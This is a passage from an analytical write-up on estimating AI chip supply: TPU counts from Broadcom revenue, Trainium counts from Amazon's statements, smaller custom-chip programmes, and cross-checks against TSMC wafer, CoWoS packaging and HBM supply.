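This price estimate should include memory. Thuener told investors that the growing memory content of custom chips was diluting Broadcom's gross margin, which makes sense only if the memory passes through Broadcom's accounts. However, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers. At $15 per gigabyte, Ironwood's 192 gigabytes cost about $2,900, more than half the cost of the chip. Leaving memory out of the formula would lower the price to about $5,200 per TPU and more than double the estimated number of TPUs.

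It is less clear how Broadcom passes on higher memory prices. If the memory in an Ironwood doubled in price and Broadcom charged its usual margin on the increase, the TPU would cost Google almost $19,000. If Broadcom passed on only the extra cost, the price would be about $14,900. A forecaster who still assumed a price of $12,000 per TPU would overcount TPUs in both cases.

### Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026

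Epoch AI's estimate for the first calendar quarter of 2026 shows the whole method at work. Broadcom had forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter and expected networking to make up about 40% of it. Epoch AI calculated Google's part as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Custom-chip revenue | $10.7 billion × 60% | $6.42 billion |
| TPU revenue | $6.42 billion × 85% | $5.46 billion |
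| Ironwood (v7) | Model median | 310,000 |
| v6e | Model median | 131,000 |
| All TPUs | Model median | 441,000 (90% range 261,000–628,000) |

The forecast was accurate. Broadcom reported $10.8 billion, almost 40% of it from networking, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The wide range comes from the other inputs. Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation runs the calculation thousands of times with different prices, margins and generation mixes.

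The $5.46 billion and the 441,000 TPUs cover different periods, so dividing the first by the second doesn't give the price per TPU. Broadcom's second fiscal quarter ran from early February to 3 May, so the first calendar quarter includes two-thirds of that quarter and the last third of the one before.

Tan put AI revenue for the first half of the fiscal year at about $19 billion, which leaves about $8.2 billion for November to January. Networking was a third of that. Assuming TPUs again made up 85% of the rest, TPU revenue was about $4.7 billion in that fiscal quarter and $5.2 billion in the calendar quarter.

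At the median prices, Epoch AI's mix of Ironwood and v6e averages about $9,700 per chip. Dividing $5.2 billion by this gives about 540,000 TPUs, which is well inside the 90% range but 22% above the model's median. Using this shortcut to extend Epoch AI's series would add a jump unrelated to supply. It is better to rerun the published model, or at least to apply the shortcut to every quarter.

### The same sum with Broadcom's latest results

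Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August and forecast $21.7 billion for the quarter to 1 November. Tan put the custom-chip share at 73% in the August quarter. The calculation below applies 73% to both quarters, keeps Epoch AI's 85% TPU share and uses the Ironwood price for every chip.

| | May–July (reported) | August–October (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
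| AI revenue | $16.7 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Custom chips, at 73% | $12.2 billion | $15.8 billion |
| TPUs, at 85% | $10.4 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Number of TPUs, at $12,000 | 860,000 | 1.12 million |

Adding a third of the first column to two-thirds of the second gives about 1.04 million TPUs for July to September. Varying only the price across Epoch AI's range gives estimates from about 850,000 to 1.27 million.

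Josh You's estimate of about 800,000 TPUs for the "third quarter" of 2026 very likely refers to Broadcom's fiscal quarter, which would explain why it looks much lower. Broadcom's custom-chip revenue rose by about 88% from the previous fiscal quarter, which fits the estimate's 65% increase in units at a somewhat higher average price. TPU revenue rose by only about 43% between the matching calendar quarters. If the estimate is for the fiscal quarter, it should be compared with 860,000, and the two figures agree if the average price is about $13,000.

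The custom-chip share for August to October is the weakest input. Tan expected revenue from both custom chips and networking to triple from a year earlier. If both grew at the same rate, custom chips would be closer to 65% of AI revenue, and the estimate for July to September would fall to about 950,000 TPUs. Broadcom will report actual results for August to October on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026).

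On the September call, Tan said that custom-chip "shipments" had grown more than 3.5 times in a year. He was almost certainly talking about dollars, not units, because custom-chip revenue grew about 3.6 times over the same period. The number of chips must have grown more slowly, since an Ironwood costs about three times as much as the v6e it replaced.

The shortcut gives about 3 million TPUs for the fiscal year to October 2026, while Peddie's production forecast for calendar 2026 is about 4 million. Part of the difference is timing, because the calendar year leaves out the last two months of 2025, which were slow, and includes the last two of 2026, which are much busier. If Broadcom keeps shipping at its August–October rate, this shift adds about 400,000 chips to the estimate. Including TPUs from MediaTek would close a little more of the gap. Production also runs ahead of sales, so the two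 figures are reasonably consistent.

### Why the generation mix matters most

In its January 2026 revision, Epoch AI sped up its assumed transitions between TPU generations on expert advice. The new version has v5e production stopping by the end of 2024, the v6e dominating by early 2025, and Ironwood starting to replace the v6e in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also lowered the top of its margin range for recent years from 70% to 65%.

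Estimated TPU computing power rose 36%, while the number of chips rose only about 5% and spending rose 2.73%, so average computing power per TPU rose about 29%.

The results moved so differently because the chips differ in price and speed. By Google's specifications, a v5e is worth about 0.2 H100e and a v6e about 0.93. A million dollars buys about 370 v5e chips (74 H100e) or about 240 v6e chips (227 H100e). Moving the same spending to the v6e triples the computing power and cuts the number of chips by a third. In the revision, lower margins made each TPU cheaper, which raised the count and offset the effect of the more expensive chips.

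Broadcom's revenue can be used to estimate Google's spending fairly precisely, but the number of chips it bought less precisely. Estimates of computing power, which forecasters most want to know, are much less precise. The least certain input is the mix of TPU generations, for which Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. Its 90% range for the v6e in early 2026 is 29,000 to 229,000 chips, a factor of about eight.

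Public launch dates are a rough guide to when each TPU was in production. Google tends to announce a TPU as production ramps up, and Broadcom was already making the v5e in volume several months before its public preview in August 2023. Epoch AI's model also assumes that Google's partners produce two classes of TPU in parallel, a cheaper one for running models and a larger one for training, but only one version at a time within each class.

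That assumption no longer holds well. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i to Google between May and July 2026, months before the chip's general release. It planned to increase those shipments in the following quarter and speed up deliveries of Ironwood to Anthropic. These two generations, both mainly for running models, now overlap because they have different buyers.

The 8i has no published price. It carries 96 gigabytes more memory than Ironwood, which at $15 per gigabyte and Broadcom's usual margin would add about $3,400 and bring the price to roughly $15,400. Its 8-bit rating is also in doubt, at either 5.10 or 2.55 H100e. If a fifth of TPU spending from July to September went to the 8i, the estimate for the quarter changes as follows:

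| Spending on the 8i | TPUs | H100e if the 8i counts as 5.10 | H100e if the 8i counts as 2.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| One-fifth | 990,000 | 2.8 million | 2.3 million |

The number of TPUs barely changes, but computing power rises by 14% with the higher rating and falls by 3% with the lower one. This uncertainty will grow as the 8i takes a larger share of spending.

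### MediaTek's share

Broadcom's accounts leave out the TPUs from MediaTek, which is working on the 8t. Tan told investors in June to expect "some diversity of sources" at Google. In September he added that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, even though work on the 8t had started earlier.

MediaTek's accounts give a rough idea of the TPU volume missing from Broadcom's accounts. In July, MediaTek still expected $2 billion of custom-chip revenue for 2026, according to *MediaTek eyes high-single-digit revenue growth, 20% ASIC share by 2027* (Liu, 2026). At $12,000 per chip, that revenue would represent about 170,000 TPUs, a small addition to Broadcom's 3 million. MediaTek has since raised its outlook. *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%* (Liu, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $5.17 billion, so a 32% rise would add about $1.65 billion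 in the fourth quarter. New chips for smartphones and other devices account for some of that growth.

The omission would be much more serious in 2027. MediaTek is aiming for 15 to 20% of a custom-chip market that it puts at $80 billion, or $12 to $16 billion. If all of this revenue came from the 8t at $12,000 each, it would mean 1 to 1.3 million chips, equivalent to 3.2 to 4.2 million H100e. The price could be lower, and the number of chips higher, because the 8t has one compute die where Ironwood has two, and MediaTek may accept a lower margin than Broadcom. But some of the revenue may come from design fees or other customers, which would reduce the number.

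MediaTek's target is also far from guaranteed. DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) describes the company as competing to become Google's sole supplier, but EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relays a Taiwanese report that design revisions had delayed a ninth-generation chip. The forecaster needs a separate estimate for MediaTek, based on its reported revenue, because raising Broadcom's total by a fixed percentage would count MediaTek chips even in quarters when MediaTek shipped none.

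### Outside buyers, other clients and racks

Broadcom delivered Ironwood in high volume to both Google and Anthropic in the August quarter, and Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027. The formula should therefore use the share of revenue from all TPU sales, including Anthropic's direct purchases. Google's capital spending has also become a less reliable check, because it doesn't include the TPUs that Anthropic buys from Broadcom.

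Anthropic may also pay a different price from Google. Epoch AI has so far valued TPUs at the price Google pays its suppliers, and plans to switch to an average across all buyers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, began recording revenue from TPU systems sold to outsiders in the second quarter of 2026. Google gets the chips for those systems from its suppliers first, so those chips must be counted only once, like the ones in the Anthropic order that several companies recorded.

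Broadcom's other clients matter more to this estimate each year. Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, and expected production shipments of a Meta chip to begin by October 2026. Two more customers have placed orders worth $6 billion in total. On the September call, an analyst added up Broadcom's planned deployments to roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. OpenAI alone accounts for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 5 in 2028, and Meta's deployments are additional. If the TPU share of custom-chip revenue fell to 70% in 2028, a forecaster who still used 85% would count 21% too many TPUs.

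Rack sales could also make the estimate too high. Tan had described Anthropic's 2025 orders as complete racks, whose price works out at around $25,000 per TPU. In June 2026 an analyst asked whether Broadcom was selling racks or chips, and Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips." If that applies to everything Broadcom has delivered, the chip price is the right one to use. But if $3 billion of the August quarter's TPU revenue came from racks, it would represent 120,000 TPUs instead of 250,000, and the quarter's total would drop from 860,000 to about 730,000.

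## Estimating Amazon Trainium and smaller custom chips from partial disclosures

The TPU method doesn't work for Trainium, because an Amazon subsidiary leads the design and no equivalent of Broadcom sells Amazon the finished chips. Marvell and Alchip earn much less from their part of the work, and a forecaster would have to know which services and parts each company charges Amazon for to use their revenue.

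Amazon doesn't report its chip purchases, and its accounts are too broad to reveal them. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so 1.1 million of them would have cost $4.4 billion in 2025. That is about 3% of Amazon's $128 billion in capital spending that year, which covered robots and satellites as well as data centres. A small error in estimating the other spending could exceed the entire cost of the chips. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's inventory to estimate how many chips Nvidia has made but not sold, but it considers Amazon's inventory uninformative because outside partners manufacture Trainium. The best evidence is therefore what Amazon chooses to disclose about chips, revenue and power.

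### Project Rainier as evidence for Trainium2

Before Amazon disclosed a total, Epoch AI estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from Project Rainier, the data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It used satellite images and Amazon's statements to track two campuses, at New Carlisle in Indiana and Madison in Mississippi. At the end of 2025, by its estimate, about 714,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle and 320,000 at Madison. Getting from these sites to a total takes two more numbers:

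total Trainium2 = chips at both sites ÷ Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

Epoch AI put Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips at 70 to 85%. The upper limit comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, most of which predated the two campuses, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI also estimated that Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips was 60 to 90%, but calls this range a rough guess. SemiAnalysis had described Anthropic as the only large outside user, with needs well above Amazon's own. Amazon's rental revenue from Trainium2 also grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after Rainier came online.

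| Case | Chips at both sites | Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest shares | 1.03 million | 85% | 90% | 1.35 million |
| Midpoint shares | 1.03 million | 77.5% | 75% | 1.8 million |
| Lowest shares | 1.03 million | 70% | 60% | 2.5 million |
| Midpoint shares, 500,000 chips at New Carlisle | 0.82 million | 77.5% | 75% | 1.4 million |

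Epoch AI's full model, which also varies the number of chips at each site, gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's first published figure was higher still, at about 2.5 million. It matches the lowest-share case, perhaps by coincidence.

In February 2026 Amazon reported that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which is near the bottom of the model's range. Epoch AI's first estimate was almost 80% too high.

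The site counts are a more likely cause of the miss than the shares, which could explain it only if both were close to their upper limits. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips at New Carlisle by October 2025 and planned 1 million by the end of the year. In February it still gave only "500,000+" for Project Rainier, a name it often uses for New Carlisle alone. With 500,000 chips there instead of 714,000, the midpoint shares give almost exactly the total that Amazon disclosed.

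Epoch AI's own delivery estimates also cast doubt on the site counts. After adopting Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips, it used SemiAnalysis's production data to assign about 300,000 to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second half. That makes 750,000 by the middle of 2025, the number Epoch AI estimated was already running at the two campuses. That would have left no Trainium2 chips for Amazon's own services, Anthropic's older capacity or servers awaiting installation.

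A building's size and power supply limit how many chips it can hold, but we can't tell from them how quickly Amazon fills it. Dividing by uncertain shares then magnifies any error. At the midpoint shares, every 100,000 chips wrongly counted at New Carlisle add about 170,000 to the total.

### The wafer forecast and the meaning of "landed"

Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast, based on packaging allocations, came much closer. It was about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025 alone. SemiAnalysis's production data imply that 2024 output was about a quarter of 2025 output, which adds 275,000 chips and brings the two-year total to just under 1.4 million.

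The same forecast included about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025, which was too early. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in April 2026 that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026". TSMC may have packaged some chips earlier, but a forecaster who counted all 180,000 as delivered in 2025 would have added about 230,000 H100e too soon, equal to a quarter of the computing power of all Trainium2. Packaging allocations are a better guide to deliveries of a chip already in volume production than of one that has yet to launch.

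Amazon's figure of "over 1.4 million" probably means less than 1.5 million. Whether "landed" means delivered or running is less clear, though Amazon said in the same sentence that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed", which makes running more likely. Jassy said in July that Amazon typically buys servers a few months before putting them into service, according to the transcript in VectorShift (2026).

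Amazon was receiving about 108,000 Trainium2 chips a month in late 2025. At that rate, if 1.4 million is the number delivered by 5 February, about 1.28 million had arrived by the end of December. If it is the number running on 5 February and installation takes three months, about 1.6 million had arrived by the end of December. 1.4 million is a reasonable estimate for the end of December, but the error could be closer to 15% than to the 10% Epoch AI suggests.

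Older Amazon chips are much harder to count. SemiAnalysis's data imply that Amazon received about 200,000 first-generation Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, while an estimate from the research firm Omdia implies about 1 million. Each chip has about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed, so the two figures come to about 40,000 and 200,000 H100e. Even the larger figure is about 1% of the world stock at the end of 2025.

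### Trainium3 from statements about chips

Amazon's 2026 statements either combine Trainium with Nvidia GPUs or give only a rate. In April, Amazon (2026) reported that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the past 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. A Trainium share of 50 to 60% seems reasonable, because Amazon would probably have said so if the share were near two-thirds. That gives 1.05 to 1.26 million Trainium chips.

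If the 12 months ended in March 2026, about 890,000 of these were Trainium2 chips delivered between April and December 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. The remaining 160,000 to 370,000 would have arrived in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon received about 335,000 Trainium2 chips in the last quarter of 2025, so deliveries may have held steady or dipped during the change to Trainium3.

In October Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the rate works out as:

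31.5 million ÷ 14 = 2.25 million chips a year, or about 570,000 a quarter

Rounding to the nearest second changes this estimate by only about 4%. Trainium's share of the chips, which Jassy didn't give, is a far larger uncertainty. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, translates his remark as "AI accelerator", which would exclude Amazon's Graviton processors. Applying the April share of 50 to 60% gives 280,000 to 340,000 Trainium chips a quarter. Amazon plans to install about 250,000 Nvidia GPUs a quarter. If Amazon is already installing GPUs at that pace, about 320,000 chips are left for Trainium, which supports this range.

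The October rate is only about 7% above the number of chips Amazon received in the year to April. Amazon's capital spending is on course to rise from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026, and much of the increase must be going into buildings and more expensive chips. Growth in Amazon's computing power now depends mostly on how fast newer chips replace older ones.

That transition is the least certain part of the estimate. SemiAnalysis had expected a large rise in Trainium3 output only in the second half of 2026. If Trainium3 made up between a quarter and three-quarters of Trainium installations in the third quarter, those installations added 230,000 to 380,000 H100e, or about 4 to 7% of Nvidia's estimated sales in that quarter. A plausible range for all of 2026 is 200,000 to 600,000 Trainium3 chips, assuming that Amazon receives about 300,000 Trainium chips a quarter and that few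 of those in the first half of the year were Trainium3.

Deliveries from January to September 2026 would then be roughly 0.7 to 1.05 million Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips. If a third of them were Trainium3, the combined stock of both generations reached about 1.7 million H100e by the end of September. The estimate falls to 1.4 million if deliveries were at the low end and included no Trainium3, and rises to 2.3 million if they were at the high end and were all Trainium3. Even 2.3 million is under 6% of a world stock of about 40 million H100e.

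### Turning revenue into units

Amazon reports a "run rate" for its chips business, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figure was over $10 billion in February, covering Trainium and Graviton, and over $20 billion in April, when it also included Nitro, Amazon's chips for networking, storage and security in its servers. CEO Andy Jassy gave quarterly growth of nearly 40%, so sales hadn't doubled. With Nitro included, the previous quarter's run rate was already about $14 billion. By July the run rate had passed $25 billion, according to Amazon.

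Since this revenue is largely rent, a figure that Jassy offered in April is more useful. Amazon (2026) quotes him as estimating a run rate of about $50 billion if the business sold the chips it produced that year to Amazon's cloud division and others. A forecaster can treat this as hypothetical chip sales:

Trainium chips = $50 billion × Trainium's share ÷ price per chip

Neither the price per chip nor Trainium's share of the $50 billion is public. A Trainium2 that costs $4,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 60% gross margin, similar to Broadcom's on TPUs, or $16,000 at 75%, similar to Nvidia's. If Trainium accounts for 40 to 70% of the $50 billion, the revenue implies between 1.25 and 3.5 million chips a year. The unit statements imply about 1.1 to 1.4 million, which overlaps only the bottom of that range. Trainium3 has 50% more memory than Trainium2 and probably costs more, which would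 lower the revenue-based estimate. The unit statements should take priority because they require only one assumption, which has a much narrower range.

In April, Amazon also reported more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium. These are payments for future computing time, and Jassy said in July that customers were signing most new AI contracts for at least five years. Dividing the commitments by a chip price would therefore compare several years of rent, which includes the cost of buildings and electricity, with the price of hardware alone.

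### Turning power into units

OpenAI has committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic can secure up to 5 gigawatts. Dividing each figure by the power per chip, including server overheads, gives the number of chips. The power ranges below for Trainium3 and Trainium4 are assumptions.

| If all 2 gigawatts went to | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
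|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 0.9 kW | 2.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Trainium3 | 1.0–1.5 kW | 1.3–2.0 million | 1.7–2.5 million |
| Trainium4 | 1.5–2.5 kW | 0.8–1.3 million | 3.0–5.1 million |

For a given number of gigawatts, a newer generation means fewer chips but more computing power. If Amazon's gigawatts include cooling and other building loads, all of these numbers are too high. Anthropic's "up to" 5 gigawatts is a maximum that covers "current and future generations" of Trainium. It may include chips that Anthropic already uses, and a million Trainium2 chips would account for 0.9 gigawatts.

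Trainium4's timing limits how much supply it can add before 2028. In April, Jassy said it was about 18 months from broad availability, or around October 2027. Amazon could install some earlier for its own use or for Anthropic, but Trainium3's slow start suggests small volumes at first. Fifty thousand Trainium4 chips would add about 190,000 H100e. Given the timing, the first part of OpenAI's capacity will probably use Trainium3, so converting all of it at Trainium4's rating would overstate supply in 2027.

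### Trainium as a merchant chip

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium chips in late 2027 for use outside its own data centres, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) identifies the chip as Trainium3. Sales would begin at about the time Trainium4 becomes widely available, so Amazon could keep making Trainium3 after its own cloud has started moving to the newer chip.

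Once Amazon begins selling Trainium chips to outside customers, its statements about the chips it has installed will no longer cover all Trainium output, and forecasters will need to add the chips sold to others. Xie and colleagues note that Annapurna has had its own profit-and-loss account since Amazon moved it out of the cloud division in December 2025. If Amazon published that account, forecasters could more easily estimate Trainium sales from revenue, though they would still need to separate out Graviton sales.

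Amazon has also announced a low-latency version called Trainium3SR, which relies on fast on-chip memory (SRAM). It should be counted separately because its speed and memory needs may differ greatly from the standard Trainium3's.

### The smaller programmes

Several other companies make accelerators that Epoch AI's sales data leave out. Most disclose even less than Amazon:

| Chip or company | What is public | What it means for the count |
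|---|---|---|
| Meta MTIA | "Hundreds of thousands" deployed by March 2026 | Mostly older chips, each a small fraction of an H100 |
| Microsoft Maia | Some deployment | No basis for a unit estimate |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Broadcom has begun shipments, with 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 | Small so far, much larger from 2027 |
| Intel Gaudi | Target of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025 | Intel probably missed the target |
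| Cerebras | A major deal with OpenAI and a partnership with Amazon | Little information on shipments |
| Groq | Expected $500 million of revenue in 2025 | Nvidia has since licensed its designs |

A large number of chips can still add little computing power. If Meta had 500,000 older MTIA chips and each was worth a tenth to a fifth of an H100, they would add only 50,000 to 100,000 H100e. A Gaudi 3 is worth roughly one H100, so Intel's full target would have added up to 250,000 H100e. But Intel missed a $500 million sales target for Gaudi in 2024, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory.

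Epoch AI judges that the chips it leaves out probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into individual companies, estimates of who uses the supply of memory and packaging, and the view that it would have heard more about any chip business as large as AMD's or Amazon's. The last argument is weaker for a company like Microsoft, which can install its own chips without selling any. The omitted makers that Epoch AI discusses are also all American, though Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba design accelerators too. Still, 10% of the stock at the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100e, more than twice the computing power of all Trainium2, so the limit looks generous for that date.

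It probably still held in autumn 2026. Broadcom's custom-chip revenue for the fiscal year to October was about $40 billion, and customers other than Google and Anthropic accounted for roughly 15%, or $6 billion. If those customers got as much computing power per dollar as Ironwood TPUs provide, they added about 1.2 million H100e. Including Intel's full target and Meta's older chips would bring this to at most 1.6 million. Ten percent of a world stock of 40 million is 4 million, so Maia, the start-ups and everyone else would have to add another 2.4 million to reach that share.

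OpenAI's Jalapeño chip could change this. The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would provide about 2.8 million H100e if the chip matches Ironwood's computing power per watt, and about 4.6 million if it matches Rubin's. The plan for 2028 is more than 5 gigawatts, or at least 11 to 18 million H100e on the same assumptions. A fixed allowance of 10% for "other chips" would not show when that capacity arrives, so Jalapeño and Meta's new chips should have their own lines in the supply projection from 2027, with a smaller allowance for Maia and the start-ups.

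## Testing the sum against wafers, packaging and memory

Each vendor estimate comes from different evidence, so the estimates can add up to more chips than the factories can make. If a forecaster raised the 2025 estimates for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by 20% each, every increase would be well within the uncertainty for that vendor, but the four companies together would need almost $38 billion of high-bandwidth memory. Memory makers sold only about $35 billion of it to all customers that year.

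To catch this error, Epoch AI built a model of the components that go into AI chips. It estimates the world supply of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM in each quarter and compares it with the amount used in the four designers' chips. Epoch AI says one purpose of the model is to check its own chip sales estimates. The data were last updated on 23 July 2026 but cover only 2024 and 2025, so forecasters can use them to check a forecast's starting stock but not its later years.

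### Estimating the supply of each component

TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each manufacturing process. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to get the number of wafers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the 3-nanometre processes brought in $8.01 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. The 5-nanometre family, which includes the 4-nanometre processes used for Hopper and Blackwell, brought in $10.08 billion, or 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for such chips, so dividing its total by 0.9 gives a world supply of about 1.09 million wafers for the quarter. The world total for 2025 is about 3.8 million.

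SemiAnalysis counted 1.19 million TSMC wafers at 3 nanometres in 2025, while Epoch AI's method gives 1.28 million. The 8% gap may come from using the same wafer price all year, because TSMC's prices vary by process version and customer.

TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' year-end figures. The analysts put CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes steady growth between those dates and adds up the months, which gives about 640,000 wafers for 2025. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 would give 840,000, about 30% too many, because TSMC had much less capacity in January than in December.

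Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars. Micron has put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs gave a similar figure for 2025. To divide the annual totals into quarters, Epoch AI uses the accounts of individual memory makers:

world HBM sales = one maker's HBM revenue ÷ that maker's market share

Micron's HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in its fiscal fourth quarter of 2025. Dividing that by a 21% market share would give $9.5 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole HBM market in the third calendar quarter. The market shares come from one research firm, Counterpoint, and may be wrong in any given quarter, so Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual totals.

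### Converting chips into components

Three formulas convert a number of finished chips into the components that went into them:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per logic wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield)

HBM cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

"Chips per logic wafer" means the number of dies that fit on a wafer divided by the number of compute dies in each chip. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it.

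For example, according to Epoch AI's *B200 cost breakdown*, Nvidia's B200 (the original Blackwell) has two compute dies of about 800 square millimetres and 192 gigabytes of memory at about $15 per gigabyte. The breakdown's central estimate for die yield is 60%, and its range for packaging yield is 65 to 95%, with a midpoint of 80%.

The number of chips per wafer follows from their size. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 64 of these dies, or 32 pairs. For packaging, Epoch AI estimates the size of the interposer from the compute dies and the memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimetres per stack. If the B200's two dies sit side by side with four stacks along each long edge, the interposer measures roughly 54 by 55 millimetres, and 16 fit on a wafer. A million B200s then need:

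| Component | Calculation | Amount needed | Share of 2025 world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1,000,000 ÷ (32 × 0.60 × 0.80) | 65,000 wafers | 1.7% |
| CoWoS | 1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.80) | 78,000 wafers | 12% |
| HBM | 1,000,000 × 192 × $15 ÷ 0.80 | $3.6 billion | 10% |

A million B200s would use about an eighth of the year's packaging but less than a fiftieth of its advanced logic. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 95% would cut the wafers, packaging and memory required by 16% each. Epoch AI assumes that Blackwell's yields improved during 2025, so using a single yield for the whole year overstates what the later chips needed.

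Older chips used much less packaging. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes the H100 as one 814-square-millimetre die with six positions for memory stacks. By the same geometry, about 28 H100s fit on a packaging wafer. The simpler type of CoWoS they use yields 95 to 99%, so a wafer produces about 27 good H100s, compared with about 13 good B200s.

Memory can become the tighter limit even if the number of chips stays the same. If all of the 2025 supply had gone into B200s, there would have been enough packaging for 8.2 million chips and enough memory for 9.7 million, so packaging would have been the limit. Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with the B200's 192. At the same price and yields, there would have been enough memory for only 6.5 million Blackwell Ultras, but still enough packaging for about 8.2 million.

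### Matching sales to production

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer 10 weeks before the sale and that the chip enters packaging 8 weeks before it. It dates the memory to the start of packaging too, because that is when TSMC commits the memory to a particular chip. For packaging and memory, the conversion is:

components used in a quarter = ⅓ × that quarter's chip sales + ⅔ × the next quarter's chip sales

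If a vendor sells 900,000 chips in one quarter and 1.2 million in the next, it packages about 1.1 million in the first quarter. Comparing first-quarter sales with that quarter's packaging capacity would understate how much capacity the vendor used by 18%. For logic, the weights are 23% and 77%.

Epoch AI has used several lags for logic, including 12 weeks in its FAQ (Epoch AI) and 16 weeks in another version of the analysis. The choice makes little difference to the test because the four designers used only a small share of advanced logic.

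The formula uses sales from the following quarter, so estimating HBM use in the last quarter of 2025 requires sales for early 2026. Epoch AI estimated AMD's sales for that period from AMD's accounts and projected Google's from Broadcom's revenue forecast. For Amazon, it extended the 2025 trend, which gave 390,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon's later statements imply only about 160,000 to 370,000 Trainium chips for that quarter, so the projection was probably too high. If the true number was the midpoint, 265,000, the model overstated HBM use in the last quarter of 2025 by only about 1% of the market.

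### Chips that vendors made but did not sell

The vendor sum leaves out unsold chips, but they have already used wafers, packaging and memory, so the component test has to include them. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the inventory in its January 2026 accounts:

| Type of inventory | Value | Components already used |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | Mostly HBM, in the part that belongs to GPUs |
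| Unfinished chips | $8.8 billion | Logic in all of them, packaging and HBM in about 70% |
| Finished chips | $8.8 billion | All three |

Nvidia records inventory at production cost, so a forecaster has to divide by that cost, not the selling price, to estimate the number of chips in it. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of the inventory to GPUs. Subtracting older H200s leaves roughly $4 to $5 billion of finished Blackwell chips. At an average production cost of about $7,500, that is around 600,000 chips. Dividing by a selling price of $43,000 would give only about 100,000.

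Epoch AI treats AMD differently because most of the chips AMD had half-finished at the end of 2025 were sold in early 2026, and the model already includes those sales. It therefore adds only memory in stock and finished chips still unsold at the end of March. AMD doesn't say how much of its $2.5 billion of finished goods is Instinct GPUs, and Epoch AI estimates 15 to 70%.

In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which left some chips with no buyer, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing this by the H20's production cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia finished most of them between January and April 2025, so they would have entered packaging from about November 2024 to February 2025.

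Packaging was tightest during that period. If a wafer holds about 28 H20s, the same as for the H100, then 650,000 of them used about 24,000 packaging wafers. TSMC's capacity over those two calendar quarters was roughly 235,000 wafers. A model that left out the stranded H20s would count about a tenth of that capacity as spare when the lines were almost full.

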